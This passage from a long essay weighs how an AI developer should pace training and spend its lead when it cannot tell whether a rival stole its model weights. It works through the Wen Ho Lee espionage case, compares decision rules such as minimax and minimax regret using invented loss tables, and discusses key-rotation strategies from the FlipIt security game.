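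Habryka had doubted that Anthropic could stop state hackers and predicted that it would change the requirement rather than meet it. He sees the change as breaking the promise that Anthropic employees had described to him. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, but accepts that the company gave people the impression it had bound itself. Habryka has the stronger argument, because outsiders could not have based plans on a promise they knew Anthropic would drop when it became too hard to keep.

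In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, and that the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors did not meet similar standards. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

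Williams and Freund write that Anthropic will now adopt the stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. A company with such a rule that wrongly believed its model had been stolen could think it had lost its lead. It would then have one less reason to improve the security that protects the lead it still has.

### The claim that every leading lab has been penetrated

Harris and Harris go much further than Karnofsky. They wrote in April 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI labs. They had spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab employees, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. A former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence told them the labs were almost certainly severely penetrated. Lab insiders had said in earlier interviews that states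 were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on all its work.

Harris and Harris's most specific evidence concerns OpenAI. A former researcher described one flaw that gave access to the weights of OpenAI's most valuable model and another that would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said OpenAI left both unaddressed for months after its managers and security teams knew about them. A former senior intelligence official also told Harris and Harris about unpublished cases in which China had acquired Google research.

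This evidence makes spying on the labs very plausible, but it is weaker evidence that a rival has any particular model. The two flaws made a theft possible, but they don't show that one took place. The insiders' claim that weights are regularly stolen would be much more important if true, but outsiders can't check it because Harris and Harris name neither the insiders nor the stolen models.

Even so, Harris and Harris don't recommend giving up. They advise assuming that China knows all the algorithmic secrets the American labs have today, but call this "a bad reason to keep leaking" the insights the labs will develop later. They want the government to give the labs regular intelligence about threats, the National Security Agency to help test and improve their defences, and any national project to build superintelligence to use new, secure data centres. They acknowledge that security can slow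 research so much that the United States falls behind anyway, and suggest paying for tools that make secure work more convenient.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give some reason to think that at least some protection is practical. They identify 44 ways algorithmic insights can leak, but find that the first two of their five levels of protection put little burden on an organisation and that the third is probably achievable within an ordinary company. The top two would require major changes to how people work, including limits on their travel and communication.

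Harris and Harris also want much stricter vetting of researchers, partly because Chinese intelligence pressures people with relatives in China. If this pressure is common, vetting could prevent some leaks. It could also cast suspicion on innocent people, as it did in a famous American case.

### The W88 warhead and Wen Ho Lee

Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory designed the W88, a compact nuclear warhead that American submarines carry on Trident missiles. In 1995, American analysts studying China's nuclear tests began to suspect that China had used stolen information to develop a similar warhead. The same year, someone gave the CIA a Chinese document from 1988 that contained classified details of the W88. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent this person, but American analysts still judged the details genuine.

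The Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, searched for the source of the leak and pointed the FBI to Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos who had visited China. The New York Times reported the suspected theft in March 1999, and Los Alamos fired Lee two days later.

Investigators never found evidence that Lee had given China information about the W88, but they found that he had copied a large amount of classified computer code for simulating nuclear weapons onto an unsecured system and portable tapes, some of which they could not recover. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling classified information, but none of passing secrets to another country. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count in September 2000. Prosecutors dropped the rest. The judge sentenced him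 to the time he had already served and apologised for how the government had held him. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks to the press.

The suspicion also harmed the laboratories. In April 1999 the Energy Secretary stopped classified computer work at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories for about two weeks. Congress then created a new agency to run the weapons programme and required lie-detector tests for some employees. Asian American groups called on scientists to boycott the laboratories, which made recruitment harder. In 2002 a commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, warned that the Energy Department's security practices risked damaging its science and its security.

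The lie-detector tests had the same problem with false alarms that a developer has. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered an example with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. Even on generous assumptions about the test's accuracy, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also have flagged about 1,600 innocent people.

The leak itself was probably real. American intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that China had used espionage to obtain at least basic design information on several modern American warheads, including the W88. They didn't know whether it had any blueprints, and they couldn't work out how much of its progress came from spying and how much from its own research, published material and contact with foreign scientists.

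Nobody has ever established who gave China the W88 information. Many people at other government agencies and at defence contractors also had access to it. A Justice Department review led by the federal prosecutor Randy Bellows found in 2000 that the Energy Department had misled the FBI about the evidence and had narrowed the search to Lee too soon. The FBI did not extend the investigation well beyond Los Alamos until late 1999, when the Chinese document was 11 years old.

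## Decision rules when theft can be neither confirmed nor ruled out

Like the investigators in the W88 case, a developer that suspects a theft may never learn what happened, but it still has to decide how fast to train its next model. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. Two developers with the same evidence and the same losses can adopt different policies if they follow different rules.

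### Why a single probability may be unjustified

The break-even formula needs a probability of theft, and the earlier examples mostly used 26%. That figure rested on invented estimates of how likely a theft was beforehand and how likely the developer was to notice one. A real developer has little evidence for either. Suppose its advisers put the chance of theft beforehand anywhere from 10% to 60%, and the chance of noticing one anywhere from 20% to 80%. If no alarm sounds, Bayes' rule gives a probability of theft of 2% for the most optimistic pair of estimates and 55% for the most pessimistic. The developer would have no good reason to choose 26% over 15% or 40%.

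A developer can't estimate the probability of theft from ignorance alone by treating every possibility as equally likely, because the result depends on how the possibilities are listed. If the model is listed as either secret or stolen, the probability of theft is 50%. If the list is no theft, a one-time theft and continuing access, it is 67%.

John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that nobody can put a number on every probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on theories of imprecise belief. A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg supports him. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes it with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, while urn B holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100. People typically don't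 care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing red from urn B can explain this, because preferring urn A for a bet on red implies that red is less than 50% likely in urn B, preferring it for a bet on black implies the same about black, and the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

A developer guessing at theft is like someone betting on urn B, and it can represent its doubt with a set of probabilities instead of one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard way to update such a set on evidence is to apply Bayes' rule to each probability in it. Doing this produces the range from 2% to 55%.

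The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that rational people need a single probability, not a range. Suppose someone offers a developer two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if the model is secret and costs $10 if it is stolen, and the second does the reverse. Together they guarantee a profit of $5. But a developer whose probabilities range from 10% to 80%, and who judges each bet by the least favourable one, would refuse both. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not established his case. In any case, a developer can avoid this trap by planning its decisions together, since it would then treat the two bets as a package worth $5.

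### Expected loss

The next table adds two policies to the earlier invented example. In the first, a hedge, the developer partly slows down and keeps protecting its models. In the second, it races and stops protecting its models, which leaves later ones open to theft.

| Policy | Loss if secret | Loss if stolen | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the lead | 10 | 70 | 70 | 25 |
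| Hedge | 20 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Race | 40 | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Stop protecting | 60 | 65 | 65 | 50 |

In both columns, the loss from stopping protection is 20 higher than the loss from racing, so the developer can reject that option whatever the chance of theft. This result depends on the assumed numbers. If security slowed research badly and a thief would take the next model anyway, stopping protection could lead to a smaller loss than racing with full protection.

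The usual rule is to choose the policy with the lowest expected loss. If *p* is the probability of theft, the expected loss is 10 + 60*p* for spending the lead, 20 + 30*p* for the hedge and 40 + 5*p* for racing.

| Chance of theft | Spend the lead | Hedge | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 23 | 40.5 |
| 26% | 25.6 | 27.8 | 41.3 |
| 50% | 40 | 35 | 42.5 |
| 80% | 58 | 44 | 44 |
| 90% | 64 | 47 | 44.5 |

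Slowing down is best when the chance of theft is below one in three, the hedge is best from there to 80%, and racing is best above 80%. The earlier comparison of slowing down with racing put the break-even at 55%, but at that probability the hedge beats both by about six points. With the hedge available, the developer needs much stronger evidence of theft before it races.

One objection is that nobody can defend the probability in the formula. At 26%, spending the lead beats the hedge by only about two points, and at 55% it does six and a half points worse than the hedge. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, describe this worry about climate policy. A policy that is best under someone's preferred probabilities may be bad, or even catastrophic, under others that the evidence allows.

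They also quote a reply from the philosopher John Broome, who would keep expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". Doubt about the probability can also favor spending the lead, which would beat the hedge by more than nine points if the right figure were 2%. And since each expected loss rises linearly with *p*, only the average of the plausible figures matters. A developer that finds 12% and 40% equally plausible should act as if the chance were 26%. This reply works for anyone willing to say how plausible each figure is, but not for a developer that has no basis for weighting 12% against 40%, because choosing the weights raises the same problem again.

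Even without weighting the probabilities in the range from 2% to 55%, all the advisers can agree not to race, because the hedge beats racing at every probability below 80%. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper in economic theory, calls it "objectively rational" to prefer one option to another if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. The advisers can't agree on whether to spend the lead or hedge, because spending is better at 2% and hedging is better at 55%.

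### The worst-case rule

The minimax rule doesn't require an estimate of the probability of theft. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) defines a minimax policy as one whose greatest possible loss is no larger than that of any other policy. The worst loss is 70 for spending the lead, 50 for the hedge and 45 for racing, so a developer following this rule races.

The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. If the chance of theft were 1%, the expected loss would be about 40 from racing and about 11 from spending the lead. A developer following the rule would still race, losing 30 more points in 99 cases out of 100 in order to lose 25 fewer in the other one.

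Wald thought the minimax rule seemed reasonable when a probability doesn't exist or the person choosing doesn't know it. He also showed that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax policy has the lowest expected loss under the least favourable probabilities. In the table, the least favourable probability is a 100% chance of theft, because the developer's best achievable loss keeps rising as theft becomes more likely. A developer that adopts the minimax rule to avoid guessing the probability of theft therefore behaves as if it were certain that a rival has its model.

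Economists have also tried to justify the rule from basic conditions on rational choice. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that the mathematician John Milnor's justification requires the possible outcomes in different states of the world to overlap. If one state is always worse than the others, a person can ignore it without breaking Milnor's conditions. Theft is such a state here once stopping protection is excluded as an option, because the losses run from 10 to 40 if the model is secret and from 45 to 70 if it is stolen. The developer can therefore satisfy Milnor's conditions without concentrating on the possibility of theft.

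Wald's rule can also make evidence useless, as Savage (1972) complained in *The Foundations of Statistics*. Suppose investigators can tell a secret model from a stolen one with 99% accuracy. If the developer spends its lead when they report that the model is secret and races otherwise, its expected loss falls from 40 to about 10 when the model is secret. When the model is stolen, their occasional mistakes raise it from 45 to 45.25. Because this increase makes the worst case worse, a developer that follows Wald's rule races whatever the investigators report. This is a more serious fault than pessimism, since a developer that could never learn from an investigation would have no reason to pay for one.

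Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule for sets of probabilities is less extreme. The developer finds each policy's highest expected loss under any probability in its set, then chooses the policy where that loss is lowest. With a range from 2% to 55%, the highest expected losses are 43 for spending the lead, 36.5 for the hedge and about 43 for racing, so the developer hedges. With a range from 0% to 100%, the rule would be the same as Wald's. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people whose preferences meet a short list of conditions choose as if they followed this rule. One condition, aversion to uncertainty, is that a mixture of two equally good options must be at least as good as either, because the mixture spreads the risk.

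Every policy in the table does worse if the model is stolen, so only the top of the range affects the choice. If the most pessimistic adviser's estimate rises from 30% to 35%, the developer switches from spending the lead to hedging, even if nine others think theft is very unlikely. If it rises to 85%, the developer races. Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules give too much power to the most extreme probabilities. The best answer is to be strict about which estimates get into the set. An estimate of 85% belongs there only if someone can show that the evidence allows it, and new evidence can remove it, whereas only proof can remove the worst case from Wald's rule.

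### The regret rule

Savage preferred to minimise the greatest regret, where regret is the difference between a choice's loss and the lowest loss possible in the same situation. If the model is secret, the lowest possible loss is 10, and the regrets are 0 for spending the lead, 10 for the hedge and 30 for racing. If it is stolen, the lowest possible loss is 45, and the regrets are 25, 5 and 0 in the same order. The hedge's greatest regret is 10, against 25 for spending the lead and 30 for racing, so the developer hedges.

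Savage also allowed people to choose at random between policies. A developer could roll a die, spend the lead if it lands on six, and hedge otherwise. Its expected regret would then be about 8.3 whether or not the model was stolen. That is only slightly less than the hedge's maximum regret, and few boards would want to explain a random choice to shareholders.

The regret rule doesn't need a probability either, but unlike the worst-case rule it doesn't focus only on theft, because harm that is the same under every policy cancels out, as it does in the break-even formula. Savage imagined a critic who had calculated that another choice had a lower expected loss. He would reply that he was too unsure of his own probabilities to act on the calculation, but was confident that his chosen act could never lose him more than a small amount. He thought this answer reasonable when the greatest regret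 is small compared with what the alternatives risk. The hedge meets that condition fairly well, since both alternatives risk at least two and a half times as much.

A well-known objection to minimax regret, which Savage credits to the statistician Herman Chernoff, is that adding an option can change the choice even if nobody takes the new option. Suppose the rival offers a deal in which both sides stop training for a year and give each other access to their best models. If the developer's model is still secret, the developer gives away its lead by accepting, and its loss is 60. If the rival already has the model, the developer gives up little and gains a year for safety work, so its loss is 10. The lowest possible loss after a theft therefore falls from 45 to 10, which raises the regret of every other policy in that case by 35.

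| Policy | Regret if secret | Regret if stolen | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the lead | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Hedge | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Race | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Deal | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The developer now races instead of hedging, even though it rejects the deal and nothing about racing or hedging has changed. Savage compared this kind of behaviour to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and so buys a duck instead of a chicken.

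The result is also a poor choice. A developer that tossed a coin between the hedge and the deal would have an expected loss of 40 if the model is secret and 30 if it is stolen. Racing has expected losses of 40 and 45, so it is never better than the coin toss. Racing also no longer has the lowest expected loss at any probability of theft, because the hedge has a lower one below 80% and the deal has a lower one above 36%. If the rule allows random choices, as Savage's version does, the developer would choose the hedge with a probability of five eighths and the deal with three eighths, and would never race. Allowing random choices doesn't answer Chernoff's objection in general, though, because a new option that nobody uses can still change the choice, as Savage describes.

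Savage replied that nobody should claim the rule finds the best act. He saw it as a rule of thumb for cases where people's probabilities are too vague to use. It fails here because it no longer meets his own condition that the choice should risk little. With the deal available, even the lowest greatest regret is 35, close to the hedge's 40. He also thought the behaviour made more sense for a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might compromise on duck after hearing that goose is available, because some members now have more to give up. The managers of an AI company who disagree about theft are such a group. Under the original table, those sure of secrecy think the hedge loses 10 points and those sure of theft think it loses 5, which makes it a natural compromise. In the preface to the 1972 edition, however, Savage listed minimax rules among the ill-founded methods of statistics.

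The problem also arises over time. If the rival withdraws the deal, the developer must decide whether to keep measuring its regret against an offer it can no longer accept. If it does, it races, and if it doesn't, it goes back to hedging. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) points out that it is not clear whether the menu of options used to measure regret should include lost opportunities. The paper describes when people who include them will stick to their plans, which is some reason to include them. But a developer that did so would be racing because of an expired offer, which would be hard to defend.

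### Robust decision making

The rules so far assume the losses are known, but the developer knows no more about them than about the chance of theft. Robust decision making, a method from RAND, tests how a policy performs when such assumptions change. Lempert and Popper recall that it grew out of work there in the early 1990s, when Lempert was studying climate change, Popper was studying eastern Europe's move to market economies, and Steve Bankes was asking how imperfect computer models could still help with policy.

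Lempert, Popper and Bankes describe the method in detail in *Shaping the next one hundred years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to test a proposed policy in many plausible futures. They look for the conditions under which it does badly, revise it, and test it again. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the book's definition of a robust strategy as one with small regret across a wide range of plausible futures, judged by several measures of value.

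They illustrate the method with a study from 2000 by David Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should add subsidies for energy-saving technology to a carbon tax. Robalino and Lempert simulated an economy of varied households and firms and compared a tax, a subsidy, and both together. They selected 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions and found the five assumptions that mattered most. Using both policies could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the technology became cheaper with scale or its users learned something from it. Finally, they searched the remaining combinations of assumptions for counterexamples. The list of conditions was more useful than any single forecast.

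Exploratory modelling has been little used in AI policy so far. The LessWrong post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* notes that there are many probabilistic forecasts about AI but no computational modelling of this kind. A small version is possible by hand, using the three policies left in the table.

### Which assumptions reverse the ranking

As before, 40 points of the loss from racing are harm from rushing. For the hedge the figure is 15, and for spending the lead it is 0. The rest of each loss is the harm from losing ground to the rival:

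| Harm from losing ground | Spend the lead | Hedge | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the model is secret | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| If the model is stolen | 70 | 35 | 5 |

Three simple assumptions relate these harms to real-world conditions. The harm from rushing is proportional to the danger from misaligned AI. After a theft, the harm from losing ground is proportional to the rival's computing power, since a rival needs chips to use what it stole. Without a theft, halving the developer's lead doubles that harm. The length of the lead doesn't matter after a theft, because the rival has caught up to the stolen version however far behind it was.

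The next table changes one assumption at a time. Losses are in the order spend, hedge, race.

| Change | Loss if secret | Loss if stolen | Policy with the lowest expected loss | Worst-case rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 20 / 40 | 70 / 50 / 45 | Spend below 33%, hedge to 80%, then race | Race | Hedge |
| Rival has half the computing power | 10 / 20 / 40 | 35 / 32.5 / 42.5 | Spend below 80%, then hedge | Hedge | Spend |
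| Rival has twice the computing power | 10 / 20 / 40 | 140 / 85 / 50 | Spend below 15%, hedge to 36%, then race | Race | Race |
| Misalignment is half as dangerous | 10 / 12.5 / 20 | 70 / 42.5 / 25 | Spend below 8%, hedge to 30%, then race | Race | Race |
| Misalignment is twice as dangerous | 10 / 35 / 80 | 70 / 65 / 85 | Spend below 83%, then hedge | Hedge | Spend |
| Lead is half as long | 20 / 25 / 40 | 70 / 50 / 45 | Spend below 20%, hedge to 75%, then race | Race | Hedge |
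| Lead is a sixth as long | 60 / 45 / 40 | 70 / 50 / 45 | Always race | Race | Race |

The worst-case rule's advice to race depends on small differences between invented numbers. If misaligned AI is more than 20% more dangerous than the original table assumes, or the rival has over a sixth less computing power, the hedge beats racing even when theft is certain. Nobody can estimate either quantity that precisely.

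Larger changes make the question of theft irrelevant. If the rival has less than about 43% of the assumed computing power, or misalignment is more than about 2.3 times as dangerous as assumed, the developer should spend its lead even if it knows the rival has its model. If its lead is less than a fifth of the assumed length, it should race even if it knows the model is secret, because the rival will soon catch up anyway. A developer that can't tell whether its model was stolen might still be able to tell that it is in one of these situations, since a rival's data centres, for instance, are much easier to see than a copied file.

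In practice, several conditions would often change at once. A rival that doubled its computing power would probably also catch up faster through its own research, which would shorten the developer's lead. Robust decision making therefore tests combinations of changes. In this example, computing power, danger and the length of the lead can each be half, equal to or twice the original. That gives 27 combinations, or 54 futures when each is tested with and without a theft. A policy counts as failing in a future if its regret there is above 20.

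| Policy | Failures in 27 futures without theft | Failures in 27 futures with theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the lead | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Hedge | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Race | 15 | 3 | 18 |

The hedge fails least often. If the model is secret, the hedge fails only when misalignment is twice as dangerous as assumed and the lead has not shrunk, because the developer should then have slowed down more. If the model was stolen, the hedge fails only when the rival's computing power has doubled and misalignment is no more dangerous than assumed, because the developer should then have gone faster.

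This pattern suggests a revised policy. The developer could hedge by default, but use its lead to slow down if misalignment proves twice as dangerous as assumed and the rival's computing power has not doubled. It would race if the rival's computing power has doubled and misalignment is no more dangerous than assumed. The revised policy fails in only 4 of the 54 futures, even though the developer has learned nothing about whether its model was stolen. The policy does require good estimates of the danger and of the rival's computing power, and the danger in particular may stay in dispute until it is too late to slow down.

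### Hidden probabilities in the count

The most important criticism of robust decision making is that it may bring back the probabilities it was meant to avoid. To say that one policy succeeds in more futures than another, someone has to decide how much each future counts. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that this weighting behaves like a probability.

Half of the 54 futures include a theft, so counting them equally means assuming a 50% chance of theft. If the chance were 26%, spending the lead would fail about 14% of the time and the hedge about 22%. The hedge fails less often only if theft is more than 40% likely. A developer therefore can't use the count to justify hedging without some idea of how likely theft is.

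One defence that Mogensen and Thorstad consider applies when the analysts are counting probabilities instead of futures. If no single probability is the correct one, the weight on each probability is not its chance of being true. They recognise that this defence doesn't work for futures, because exactly one future will happen.

The limit of 20 points also affects the result. With a limit of 15, the hedge fails in 18 futures and spending the lead fails in 15, so their order reverses. Because the limit applies to regret, adding the rival's deal could change the ranking here as well. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed limit on the loss itself, particularly for catastrophes, because a catastrophe is just as bad when it was unavoidable. With a fixed limit of 60, the hedge fails in 12 futures and the other two policies fail in 18 each, and a new offer from the rival cannot change those counts.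 However, this rule still weights the futures equally, and somebody still has to choose the limit.

Lempert and his colleagues have a good answer to part of this criticism. They wrote in 2006 that their method "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. They also accept that expected value is the right guide when the risks are well understood. Used this way, the method doesn't require anyone to count futures. The hedge fails under the same conditions whether theft is 5% or 95% likely, so managers can discuss those conditions without first agreeing on a probability.

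## Policies that hold up whether or not the model was stolen

In the earlier invented example, the hedge was the best choice over a wide range of probabilities. A real developer would have to build its hedge from decisions about how fast to train, what to guard and which safety work to do first. It can look for steps that help whether or not a rival has the model.

### The parts of a hedge

The developer can set its pace by what the rival seems able to do rather than by whether it believes the model is secret, because the rival's progress also depends on its chips and its own research. One cautious method is to assume the rival has the current model, then estimate how long it would need to train the next one with the chips it has. If that leaves plenty of time, the developer can slow down without knowing whether the model was stolen.

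Large-scale AI development needs so much hardware, often in big data centres, that the hardware is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Satellite pictures show roughly how large a data centre is, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that they can't show what its chips are computing. Released models give further evidence. For example, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks and one internal test, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

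The abilities of unreleased models are much harder to observe. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on deterring countries from building superintelligence, points out that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a model can improve considerably after training. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. The essay recommends watching for earlier signs, such as advanced chip-making and large concentrations of computing power.

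The developer can also use its lead in stages. In an earlier example, a developer that thought it led by six months spent four of them on safety and fell three months behind, because a theft had left it only one month ahead. Suppose it works in one-month stages, reviews the rival's progress after each, and stops the safety work if the race looks close. If a rival has the model, each review has a 40% chance of revealing that the race is close. If no rival has it, each review has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting so. After a theft, the developer spends an average of about 2.2 months on safety instead of four, and ends up about 1.2 months behind instead of three. If the model is secret, false alarms cut the planned safety work by only about 0.3 months on average.

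That calculation assumes that each review has an independent chance of discovering the truth. If the rival hides its work so well that no review can detect it, all four months will pass without the reviews discovering the truth. Reviewers should also weigh all the evidence so far, not only the past month's, or they will repeat the mistake of the German investigators who explained away each suspicious incident separately.

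A short first slowdown can help a developer judge the risk of a second. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI too, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. A second stage is less risky if the rival's models stop improving during the first, and if they keep improving, the developer has found this out after a one-month slowdown.

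The next model is worth protecting whether or not the last one was stolen. A developer that learned to protect its weights by keeping them in a few monitored data centres, with security that also stops insiders, would make a later international agreement on AI easier to verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that a government can check how another country uses a model only if it knows where every copy is running. They think this arrangement is the most promising way to ensure that every copy is accounted for.

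Developers don't need a lead to test their containment, build monitoring systems or study existing models while the next one trains. How much computing power they can spare depends on the race. In the corrected version of Levin's example, if the rival had no copy of developer X's model, X could put up to 64% of its computing power into safety without finishing after the rival, even on cautious estimates. If the rival had a copy, X could put in up to 20%. X can therefore commit 20% now and decide about the rest when it knows more. It should begin with work that would still be useful if X turned out to have lost its lead, such as safety methods that other developers could adopt.

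Finally, the developer should prefer steps that it can undo. It can't recall weights once it has published them. A developer convinced that China already has its model might publish the weights so that outside researchers can study them. If it was wrong, it would have given the model to China and everyone else. Waiting would do much less harm, because the developer could still publish later. A pause is only partly reversible, since the developer can resume work but can't recover the lost months, which is another reason to keep each stage short.

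Sharing research methods raises the same difficulty. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Kokotajlo's proposal that the United States and China agree to publish the architectures and training methods used in their frontier training centres. Nobody would then need to steal those methods, but if the deal collapsed, each country would still know everything it had read.

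| Part of the hedge | Main cost | When it does worst |
|---|---|---|
| Set the pace by the rival's observed capability | Intelligence work and testing | The rival has the model and hides what it is doing with it |
| Spend the lead in stages | Interrupted research and time spent on reviews | The model is secret and the lead is long, so one unbroken pause would have achieved more |
| Protect the next model | Money and slower research | The rival has continuing access through a route that the protection doesn't close |
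| Start with safety work that needs no lead | Staff and computing power taken from training | The model is secret, and the developer puts off deeper work that it had time to do |
| Prefer steps that can be undone | Giving up the benefits of publishing or of a binding promise | The rival has the model, so holding it back keeps it only from others |

### What a test for theft is worth

A developer could also pay investigators to find out whether anyone has stolen its model. *Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) uses an umbrella example to show how to value information. There is a 30% chance of rain. Carrying the umbrella costs $5 whatever the weather, and getting caught in the rain without it costs $50. Without a forecast, carrying the umbrella is best, because leaving it at home costs $15 on average. Someone who knew the weather in advance would carry it only on rainy days,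 at an average cost of $1.50, so a perfect forecast is worth $3.50.

No real forecast can be worth more than a perfect one. In *Information Collection*, a set of MIT teaching materials, de Neufville recommends calculating the value of a perfect forecast first, because it rules out any test that costs more.

A developer that spends its lead loses 10 points if the model is secret and 70 if it was stolen. The losses are 20 and 50 for hedging, and 40 and 45 for racing. If the chance of theft is 50%, the best policy without a test is to hedge, with an expected loss of 35. A developer that knew the truth would spend its lead if the model was secret and race if it was stolen. Its expected loss would be (10 + 45)/2 = 27.5, which is 7.5 points lower.

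Now suppose a real test flags 60% of thefts, but also raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where there was no theft.

| Result | How often | Chance of theft, given the result | Best policy | Its expected loss | Expected loss from hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft flagged | 32.5% | 92% | Race | 44.6 | 47.7 |
| Nothing found | 67.5% | 30% | Spend the lead | 27.8 | 28.9 |

The lowest expected loss after each test result, weighted by how often that result occurs, averages 33.25. The test therefore reduces expected loss by only 1.75 points, less than a quarter of the reduction from perfect knowledge, although it catches most thefts and rarely gives a false alarm.

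The test is worth so little because hedging was already a reasonable choice. When the test finds nothing, the developer switches to spending its lead, but a 30% chance of theft remains, so spending beats hedging by only about one point. When the test flags a theft, the developer is fairly sure of it, but racing beats hedging by only about three points, and this result occurs less than a third of the time.

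Weaker tests are worth even less. The next table keeps the false alarm rate at 5% and varies the share of thefts the test flags.

| Share of thefts flagged | Value of the test |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0 |
| 40% | 0.5 |
| 60% | 1.75 |
| 80% | 4.25 |
| 95% | 6.1 |
| Perfect test, with no false alarms | 7.5 |

A test that flags 20% of thefts has no value here, because no result gives the developer a reason to abandon the hedge. A flag raises the chance of theft to only 80%, at which point hedging and racing have the same expected loss. *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy*, which explains a 1966 paper by the decision theorist Ronald Howard, states the general rule that information has no value if it doesn't change what someone does.

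The same test can be worth more to a developer that starts with a different estimate of the chance of theft. At one in three, the developer is indifferent between spending its lead and hedging, and the 60% test is worth 4 points. The calculation leaves out another benefit: an investigation may also reveal how a thief got in, which would help protect the next model. But an investigation that takes six months may finish after the decision is made.

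Learning about the rival's computing power may be a better use of the money than testing for theft. Suppose the rival is equally likely to have half or twice the computing power the developer first assumed, and that the losses change as in the earlier table on changed assumptions. If the chance of theft is 50% and the developer learns nothing more, it should still hedge, and its expected loss is about 39. Knowing the rival's computing power for certain would reduce this loss by 5.6 points, compared with about 3.3 for the 60% test for theft. Knowing for certain whether the model was stolen would reduce it by 11.3, but nobody can provide that certainty, while analysts can learn something about computing power by counting data centres.

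### Acting on a schedule instead of on evidence

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) is a well-known computer security model of a defender that can't tell whether it has lost control. An attacker and a defender compete for a resource such as a password or a computer. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, which carries a fixed penalty. The attacker moves by breaking in, and the defender might move by changing the password or reinstalling the computer's software. Neither sees the other's moves, and in the basic game a player can find out who has control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time it has control, minus its penalties for moving.

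A defender that waits for evidence of an attack before acting could leave a quiet attacker in control indefinitely. Resetting on a schedule is better, even though some resets will be unnecessary. Sometimes a reset doesn't reveal whether it was needed. For example, changing a password shuts out anyone who stole it, but the owner doesn't learn whether anyone did.

If the defender resets often enough, attacking stops being worthwhile. Suppose a break-in is worthwhile only if it gives the attacker more than 10 days of control on average, and the defender resets every *T* days. An attacker that breaks in at a random moment keeps control for *T*/2 days on average, so attacking isn't worthwhile if *T* is below 20. An attacker that can tell when the last reset happened will break in right afterwards and keep control for almost *T* days. To deter this attacker, the defender has to reset more often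 than every 10 days.

Frequent resets make sense only if each one is a small burden. If a reset is as bad for the defender as losing 12 days of control, resetting every 10 days does more harm than never having control at all. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, advises defenders to make resets easy for themselves and break-ins hard for the attacker, for example by splitting a secret between several servers so that the attacker has to break into all of them. It also recommends resetting at irregular intervals, because an attacker that knows the timetable can return right after each reset. This counts against the common rule of changing passwords every 90 days.

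*Are We Compromised?* (Pham and Cid, 2012) adds the option of testing who has control before moving. Suppose a reset costs 10, a perfect test costs 2, and an intruder is present 30% of the time. Testing first and resetting only when necessary costs 5 on average (2 + 0.3 × 10), half as much as always resetting. But if the test misses 40% of intruders, it leaves one in place 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4), so a developer should skip a reset only if it has a good test.

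An AI developer could replace passwords and keys at irregular intervals and rebuild its servers from clean copies, without waiting for signs of an intruder. This could end a rival's ongoing access, unless the rival relies on a trusted employee who also receives the new passwords.

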